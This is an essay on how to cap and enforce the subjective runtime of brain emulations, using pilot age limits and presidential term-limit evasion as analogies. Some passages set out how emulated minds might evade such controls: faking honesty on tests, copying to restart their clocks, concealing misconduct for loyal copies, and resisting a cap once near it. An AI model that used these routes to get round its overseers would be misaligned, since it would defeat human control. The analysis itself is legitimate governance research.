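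If self-sacrificing emulations start as 1% of the workforce and their numbers grow 10% faster than everyone else's in each round of copying, they become the majority after 49 rounds. With an advantage of only 1%, this takes 462 rounds. Where copying is cheap and quick, either number of rounds might take only a few calendar years, so even a small advantage would eventually matter unless something offset it.

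In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson compares emulations to farmers, who for centuries faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their own land, and who lost out to others who used land better. Farmers competed hard without being devoted to one another. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by strangers, and he thinks applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little. He therefore expects only mild selection, for people who can calmly accept a life that ends when the money runs out.

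A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a superorganism gets its advantage from members who put the group's needs above their own lives, not from shared values in general. Its members can disagree about everything else, and agreement doesn't help if they all believe that the individual comes first. This makes Shulman's outcome easier to reach than Hanson suggests, because a group would have to preserve only that one value rather than keep all its members' values identical.

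Neither writer describes a cap that applies to everyone. If the law stopped every emulation at 200 years, self-sacrificing workers would lose part of their advantage over self-concerned ones, who would have to stop too. The self-sacrificing workers would keep the gains from running each copy for an hour at its best, because the cap allows shorter runs. To slow the selection that Shulman predicts, a government would have to restrict very short runs rather than long ones.

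A universal cap would favour other traits, such as learning quickly and producing valuable work early. Under a cap of 50 years, someone who needed 60 years to reach her best would never show it. A cap might also reduce the advantage of being patient. Sunde and colleagues find suggestive evidence, from simulations, that patient people are more likely to survive to old age. Without a cap, a population of emulations might become more patient over the centuries as reckless ones lost their savings or hardware. A cap would weaken this selection because careful emulations would have to end their careers at the same age as careless ones.

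Selection could also act on how people behave near the end. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which strategies that earned more became more common. With a known last round, defectors eventually exploited the cooperators and drove them out, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. But the simulation did not include an employer watching the players. If employers restart the saved states only of workers who stayed honest to the end, honesty in the last year will spread.

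### Loyalty to other copies

That kind of employer also gives a worker a reason to behave, if she cares about the other copies from her saved state. Her own run may end tomorrow, but if she is caught stealing, nobody will trust those copies, and they may all lose their jobs.

She does not need to care very much about the other copies. Suppose she could steal something worth a year of ordinary living, with a 50% chance of discovery. If she were discovered, 200 other copies would each lose a job worth five such years, so their expected loss is 0.5 × 200 × 5 = 500 years. The theft is not worthwhile to her if she gives another copy's interests more than 1/500, or 0.2%, of the weight she gives her own.

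The same loyalty can work against the employer. A worker who would not steal for herself might steal for 200 copies who will outlive her, or hide their thefts. Copies of one person should therefore not audit one another. Punishing 200 people for one person's theft is unfair unless the theft is good evidence about the rest. It is strong evidence about copies who separated from the thief last week, but much weaker after a century apart.

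### Random endings

Dal Bó's results suggest hiding the end date. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that, in theory, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. But *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that even experienced players often fail to cooperate when they could sustain it.

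If an operator replaced a fixed cap of 200 years with a 0.5% chance of ending each year, an emulation of any age would expect another 200 years on average, and she would never know that a given year was her last. But 22% of emulations would end within 50 years, and 8% would still be running after 500. If the cap was meant to limit value drift, the random ending would fail to do so in the emulations that had had the longest to drift. The operator could add a firm maximum to prevent this, but emulations who reached it would again know which year was their last.

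Random endings also do little to help people finish long projects; they mainly spread the risk of not finishing over the whole career. With a 2% yearly chance of ending, the average run is 50 years, and an engineer has an 82% chance of finishing a 10-year project whenever she starts it. Under a fixed cap of 50 years, she can finish only the projects she starts in the first 40, so her chance averaged over all starting dates is 80%.

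Giving no notice would also be harsh. An emulation who gets a month's notice can say goodbye and hand over her work, but she can also misbehave during that month with less fear of later consequences. Giving no notice prevents both. This is easier to accept if she slows down than if she dies.

### Retirement that misconduct forfeits

In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear explained why firms might want a mandatory retirement age even when older workers are still productive. An employer can't watch everyone, so it pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. A worker who cheats and loses her job also loses the high pay still to come. But an older worker who is paid more than she produces would like to stay on indefinitely, and the employer would lose money if she did. Both can gain by agreeing on a retirement date when she is hired.

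In Lazear's account, the fixed end of employment helps keep workers honest. High pay late in a career isn't enough by itself, because on the last day a worker has none of it left to lose. A pension that the worker would forfeit for misconduct can still deter it then. For an emulation, the natural pension is retirement at a slow speed.

If an emulation values her retirement at *V* and the chance of detection is *p*, the threat of losing it deters any misconduct worth less than *pV* to her. With a 20% chance of detection, a retirement of 40 subjective years deters misconduct worth less than eight years of life to her. The nine hours of experience that a retiree at a thousandth of human speed might get in Hanson's scenario would deter only misconduct worth less than an hour and 48 minutes. A retirement long enough to be fair therefore also deters more misconduct.

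Slow retirement makes it easier to detect an emulation's past misconduct. If she retired at a thousandth of human speed, investigators running at 1,000 times human speed would have almost two subjective years to examine her work during her first subjective minute of retirement. She could not spend much, flee or destroy evidence in that minute. Deleting her instead of retiring her would give up this advantage.

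Retirement also becomes a stronger incentive as other rewards weaken. To an emulation who discounts the future at 3% a year, a retirement that begins in 200 years is worth only 0.2% of its full value, so her incentive to stay honest has to come from her hopes for her career. With one year left, her career has little more to offer, but retirement is worth 97% of its full value. Because of the same discounting, the promise of retirement would do little to attract candidates to a 200-year post unless they were very patient.

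Employers can cheat too. A firm could falsely accuse an honest worker just before she retired, to avoid paying for her retirement. Where returns are as high as Hanson expects, retirement is so cheap that the firm would gain little. But with slower growth, retirement at human speed would be a serious expense, and firms would be tempted to make false accusations.

An employer that controlled retirement could also use it to punish disobedience. A police officer who could lose 40 years of life for refusing an illegal order would be a worse safeguard against such orders than an officer with nothing to lose. Someone other than the employer should therefore hold the retirement fund and judge accusations of misconduct. An officer found guilty should usually lose only part of her retirement, because taking all of it could amount to a death sentence for an offense such as theft.

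## Setting a limit and getting it obeyed

A person has one birthday, so a human retirement age is easy to define. An emulation's age could mean the time since an operator started that copy, the time since the scan, or her full lineage age. If lawmakers choose the wrong definition, the cap may limit almost nothing.

### Which years count

Suppose an emulation was scanned at 40 and has worked for 20 subjective years, so her lineage age is 60. The law lets each copy run for 50 years, so she has to stop at 90. If her employer copies her today, the copy has the same memories, but its clock starts at zero, so it may work until 110. Just before then, the employer can copy the copy, and the new one may work until 160. Copying her twice therefore lets the employer keep a mind in the job until a lineage age of 160 without breaking the law.

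The table compares that rule with two alternatives. It gives the lineage age at which each emulation would have to stop. It also includes a colleague who was 70 when she was scanned.

| What the law limits | The 60-year-old | Her copy, made today | A copy of that copy, made at its limit | Colleague scanned at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years for each copy's run | 90 | 110 | 160 | 120 |
| 50 years since the scan | 90 | 90 | no time left | 120 |
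| Lineage age of 90 | 90 | 90 | no time left | 90 |

The best clock depends on the harm the cap is meant to prevent. If the worry is that experience makes minds rigid, the right measure is lineage age, which counts all experience, including the years in a biological body. If the worry is value drift, the count should start from the saved state that testers last approved, and a thorough new test could fairly restart it. If the worry is that one person holds a powerful post for too long, the law should count the total years that she and all her copies have spent in the post.

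Limits on lineage age can be hard on late copies. Under a limit of 90 years, a copy made at 89 would have one year left to live or work, although it would remember the other 89. An employer can still honestly lower a worker's lineage age by restarting her from a state saved when she was 40, because the restarted worker has no memories of the later years.

Successors can also inherit experience in smaller pieces. If a 90-year-old engineer leaves notes that take two months to read, her successor gains only two months of experience by reading them and can disagree with them. Training should likewise count as the time the learner spends on it. The trained states that Shulman proposes need no special rule, because each comes from a mind that lived through the training, so its subjective age already includes those years.

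Direct transfers of memory would be harder to count. Hanson expects emulations to read only the surface of each other's minds, so such transfers may never be possible in the world he describes. If they were, the law should count the years it took to form the memories. Suppose two copies separate at 60, each works for 30 years, and engineers then combine their memories in one mind. That mind would hold memories from 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 subjective years, even though neither copy lived past 90.

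No way of counting years measures how much one copy has influenced another. A 40-year-old copy could spend three years learning a job from a 140-year-old copy of the same person. Her lineage age would be 43, but she might have adopted most of the older copy's opinions. An overseer would have to examine her to find out.

### A fixed age or a test of fitness

Aviation uses both fixed age limits and regular tests. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for air travel, does not let airline pilots fly international routes after 65. Business Jet Traveler's *Does a Pilot's Age Matter?* (2026) reports that the United States has had an age limit for airline pilots since 1959, first at 60 and since 2007 at 65. Pilots of American business jets have no legal age limit, and some employers let them fly for as long as they pass their medical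 examinations and flying checks.

Airlines want to raise the limit. At ICAO's 2025 assembly, their trade association, IATA, proposed 67 for international flights with at least two pilots. According to Jordaan's *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)*, the commission that considered the proposal called the medical science inconclusive and supported collecting more data. ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, called the proposal "soundly rejected" in its statement *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025), while IATA stressed the broad support for gathering data.

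The US Congress rejected raising pilots' retirement age to 67 in 2024, but it had a new bill before it by August 2026. In September the White House withdrew its nominee for ambassador to ICAO, according to the German news site airliners.de in *Pilotengewerkschaft bringt Trumps ICAO-Kandidaten Anderson zu Fall*. The pilots' union had opposed him, partly because, it said, he supported a higher retirement age.

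The argument continues partly because a fixed limit removes the evidence about whether it is right. ICAO (2025) asked its 193 member states about their limits and their pilots' health, and only 70 replied. It concluded that the data were too limited to decide on any particular age, partly because regulators learn nothing about pilots' health after they retire. Business Jet Traveler looked at 18 accidents between 1987 and 2023 in which the only pilot of a business aircraft became incapacitated. Five of the pilots were 68 or older and 11 were 57 or younger. But nobody knows how many business pilots of each age were flying, so we can't tell from these numbers whether older pilots are more dangerous.

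A government that capped emulations at 200 subjective years would have the same difficulty unless it let a few run longer. It could do that safely in jobs where a rigid or changed mind would do little damage.

#### Too early for some, too late for others

A fixed limit works badly when people of the same age differ widely. Suppose the age at which emulations become unfit for their work follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 years and a standard deviation of 50 years. A cap at 200 would retire half of them too early and half too late, and would miss the right date by 40 years on average.

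A cautious government might instead set the cap at about 118 years, so that only 5% of emulations would become unfit before reaching it. The other 95% would then lose an average of 88 good years each. If the standard deviation were only 10 years, the cap could be about 184 years for the same 5%, and the average loss would be under 18 years.

Copies of one person should differ much less than strangers do. A government could therefore set a separate limit for each original person, based on how her oldest copies had fared. Hanson expects emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. But copies would have different experiences, so a limit based on a few would not fit all the others exactly.

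Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Card found in 2002 that far fewer professors retired at 70 and 71 after the rule ended. The limit had ended many careers that professors wanted to continue, although wanting to continue doesn't prove that they were still good at their jobs.

#### Mistakes and cheating in tests

Testing allows each emulation to be assessed individually, but every test is another chance for a mistake. If a yearly test wrongly fails 5% of fit emulations, only 8% of those who remain fit would pass it 50 times in a row. Allowing one retest after each failure would raise that to 88%, provided the two results were independent. Independence would be easier to achieve by retesting a fresh copy that doesn't remember the previous attempt.

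People also hide their problems. *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* (Darragh, 2026), in the airline crew magazine *Aero Crew News*, says that pilots conceal things from their medical examiners because honesty could cost them a career. Jordaan reports that transport unions warned at the ICAO assembly that fear of losing a licence can deter people from seeking help. In September 2026 the US Senate passed legislation to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to report mental health problems early (KSL, *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*). A test that can end a career therefore gives examiners worse information than one that leads to treatment.

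Mental decline is especially hard to test. In *Why don't more politicians retire?*, the anthropologist Wolf-Meyer (2024) points out that a test of memory for spoken words also measures hearing, and that some people can mask their decline. Examiners' impressions of a person may also bias their judgement. He prefers a mandatory retirement age for federal employees because it is neutral and spares people an argument about their mental capacity.

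Some of these problems would be smaller for emulations. Testers could give an emulated officer perfect simulated hearing and compare her with her own younger self. She could not easily pretend to learn an unfamiliar job faster than she can, but pretending to be honest is much easier, particularly for a flexible, intelligent mind. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation and therefore to behave especially loyally, so testing her honesty in such a situation would show how she acts when she thinks someone may be watching.

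Tests are therefore a better safeguard against rigidity than against value drift. For a typical job, an employer could test whether a worker of any age still learns well. A fixed limit is easier to justify for a treaty inspector, whose changed loyalties might not show until it was too late, even though it would retire many inspectors who were still trustworthy.

Owners could cheat as well. If an unfit emulation has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an owner who tested 100 copies would almost certainly find one that passed. The examiner should therefore decide which copy to test and when, and should not accept the owner's own results.

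### Who gains from breaking the cap

An emulation who expects a long retirement has a reason to obey the limit, while one who faces deletion has almost nothing to lose by trying to stay. Even if offered a generous retirement, some would rather keep their work and influence.

An owner's motive to break the limit depends on how hard the emulation is to replace. Suppose a clerk's job takes three years to learn, and the owner trains one emulation and starts 1,000 copies from the trained state. When those clerks reach their limit, the owner can replace them all by training one new emulation. This takes three years of hardware time, or about one day per clerk. Keeping the old clerks past the limit would save the owner only that day per clerk.

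| Job | Training time | Workers who share the training | Hardware time saved per worker by breaking the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 3 years | 1,000 | about 1 day |
| Specialist with a unique post | 3 years | 1 | 3 years |
| Engineer who alone understands a large system | 80 years | 1 | 80 years |

If an emulated engineer was scanned at 40 and needed 80 subjective years to master a system, she is now 120, and so is every copy that understands it as well as she does. A cap of 120 on lineage age would force them all to stop just as they became most useful, which would give their owner a reason to break the law. If the law instead capped how long each copy could run, the owner could comply by replacing her with a new copy, but the cap would not limit her age.

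Penalties have to reflect this difference. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, an owner who weighs only costs will obey when the fine is more than ten times the gain. That fine is about 11 days of hardware costs for a clerk but 800 years for the engineer, which the owner may be unable to pay. The government would do better to focus on monitoring the few workers with rare skills than to monitor all workers equally.

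Low wages also reduce the temptation. Hanson argues that there is little profit in owning workers who earn little more than the cost of their hardware. The same should apply to keeping them past their limit. Shulman, by contrast, expects unprecedented incentives for piracy, because labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. The two claims are compatible if pirates mainly want emulations whose owners can charge far more than the hardware costs, which would again be those with skills that are hard to reproduce.

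Owners of such workers might also ask openly for a higher limit, as airlines have. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz urged President Trump to support raising the age limit for pilots to 67. According to Flying's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*, he argued that early retirement worsened the pilot shortage and raised costs. Airlines would have much less reason to care about the age limit if they could train one captain and copy her.

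### How presidents outlast their limits

Pilots have to ask a legislature to change their limit, but presidents can often change their own. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose final terms were due to expire between 2000 and 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in power. Outside the strongest democracies, the share was about half.

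All 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded, used methods that were at least arguably legal rather than simply ignoring the constitution. The table gives the main method in each attempt, with an equivalent for emulations.

| Legal route | Attempts | Successes | Equivalent for a runtime cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Raise or abolish the cap |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Copy an emulation and restart her clock |
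| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Persuade a regulator that some years don't count |
| Install a successor the president controls | 6 | 2 | Give the post to a loyal copy |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | Extend the run until an emergency is over |

Restarting the count worked every time, though five cases are too few to show that it always would. Vladimir Putin used a similar method in Russia. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a Freedom House report, describes how his 2020 constitutional amendments limited presidents to two terms but did not count terms already served, so he could stay in office until 2036 under a limit that looked strict. A cap on emulations that restarted with each copy would have the same weakness from the start.

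Installing a successor was the least successful method, because reliable successors are hard to find. Putin managed it in 2008, when he became prime minister and Dmitry Medvedev took over as president. If an emulation had to leave a powerful post, her own copy would be a much better candidate, because it would start with all her aims. This is another reason to count years in a post across all of a person's copies.

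More recent counts show that evasion is still common. Grothe and Vaughan found that in at least 36 countries, the current head of state had changed the limits or benefited from a change. More than 85% of the presidents trying to stay in office longer governed countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) counted 14 African countries whose leaders had stayed beyond two terms after evading limits, and noted that respect for limits had been improving until 2015. These studies count countries at one time, so they do not show whether presidents now evade limits more often than the one-third rate that Versteeg and colleagues found.

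Age limits have fared no better than term limits where the ruler controls the legislature. Uganda's parliament abolished the two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, which let Yoweri Museveni keep running for president. Djibouti removed its age limit in 2025 so that its president could run again. When Museveni took power in 1986, he said that Africa's problem was "leaders who want to overstay in power", but he is still president 40 years later. An emulation that is 40 subjective years old might likewise sincerely accept a cap on its lifetime, then fight it when it reaches 190.

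#### What stops them

Courts rarely prevented evasion. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which refused in 2010 to let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed, especially when broad coalitions of parties, unions, students, clergy and businesses opposed an amendment. In 2024, after their study, Senegal's Constitutional Council blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to delay an election, but it also had strong support from civil society.

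Public support alone is not enough to keep a limit in place. The Journal of Democracy reports that 30 of Africa's 54 countries have no presidential term limit, although more than three quarters of people surveyed across 34 countries support having one. Supporters also need to be able to notice an attempt to weaken the limit and organise against it. An amendment is easy to notice because it needs a public vote, but an exemption for one emulated police chief might attract no attention. A law could therefore require the government to publish every exemption and every change in how subjective time is counted.

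Those waiting for an old emulation's job would gain the most from enforcement. In a workforce of many different people, they could form a strong group. But if every candidate were a copy of the same person, perhaps nobody would want to report the old emulation.

A softer limit may be easier to enforce. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a limit if it lets them return to office after a break. Their absence also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. An emulation could leave a powerful post for ten subjective years and then apply for it again. This would help against entrenched power but not against rigidity or drift, because a break doesn't remove experience, and an emulation stored during the break would return with its mind unchanged.

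### Competition between countries

Even if a country can enforce a cap at home, it may not want to keep the cap if its rivals have none. Shulman makes this argument about rules that would hold back self-sacrificing emulations. If economies could double every few weeks, a country that allowed more productive methods could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to keep up. If they didn't, the leading country might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

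How far this applies to a runtime cap depends on what the cap costs. In today's economy, a rule that cuts output by 10% mostly leaves a country 10% poorer. In Hanson's economy, factories produce hardware for new workers as fast as they produce anything else, so lost output also means fewer workers later, and the gap keeps widening. As a simple model, suppose that a cap reduces a country's growth rate by a share *c*. By the time its uncapped rival has doubled in size *n* times, the rival will have pulled ahead by a factor of:

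2^(*n* × *c*)

If jobs take three years to learn and every worker trains separately, a 200-year cap reduces working time by about 1.5%. After 12 doublings, which take a year in Hanson's forecast, a rival without a cap would be 13% ahead. A 10% reduction would leave the rival 2.3 times as large, and a 30% reduction would leave it 12 times as large. At today's pace of one doubling every 15 years, the same gaps would take 180 years to appear, giving governments much longer to negotiate.

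Shulman's argument is therefore strong against a rule that greatly reduces output and fairly weak against a long cap. Copying trained workers would reduce the output lost under a long cap even further. The cap would even help a country compete if old emulations became rigid and their employers were slow to replace them. Competitive pressure against the cap would return in industries that depended on a few very experienced minds, possibly including weapons research.

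Aviation shows that countries can share a limit even when their domestic rules differ. AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand among the countries that let pilots work until they no longer meet medical standards, but those countries' pilots still have to stop flying international routes at 65. The limit works partly because an aircraft has to land in another country, where officials can refuse a pilot who is too old. Emulations could do much of their work without leaving their own country, and a foreign customer might see only the finished work. Countries could refuse to buy it without proof of the workers' ages, but they would need a way to check that proof.

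Enforcement therefore leads to surveillance. Hanson says that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. Speed makes the task harder, because an inspector who visited once a calendar year could miss a thousand subjective years of illegal running by an emulation at speed 1,000. To enforce a cap on every emulation, inspectors would have to monitor all the hardware that could run one, including private machines.

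Some of the necessary records might exist anyway. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable histories of their own copying, and employers would want to know whom they were hiring. Short-lived inspectors could make monitoring less intrusive, but someone would still have to enforce the limits on the inspectors. Shulman notes that regulation might be difficult without emulated police officers, whose values would also have to stay stable.

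A cap that applied only to trusted posts would need far less surveillance. A government that wanted no police officer with a lineage age above 100 could check its officers' records and refuse to employ anyone who had none. It would not need to track the ages of emulations doing other work on private machines. Countries that signed a treaty could check one another's inspectors in the same way before letting them in. A very old emulation outside those posts could still be dangerous, but she would lack government authority.
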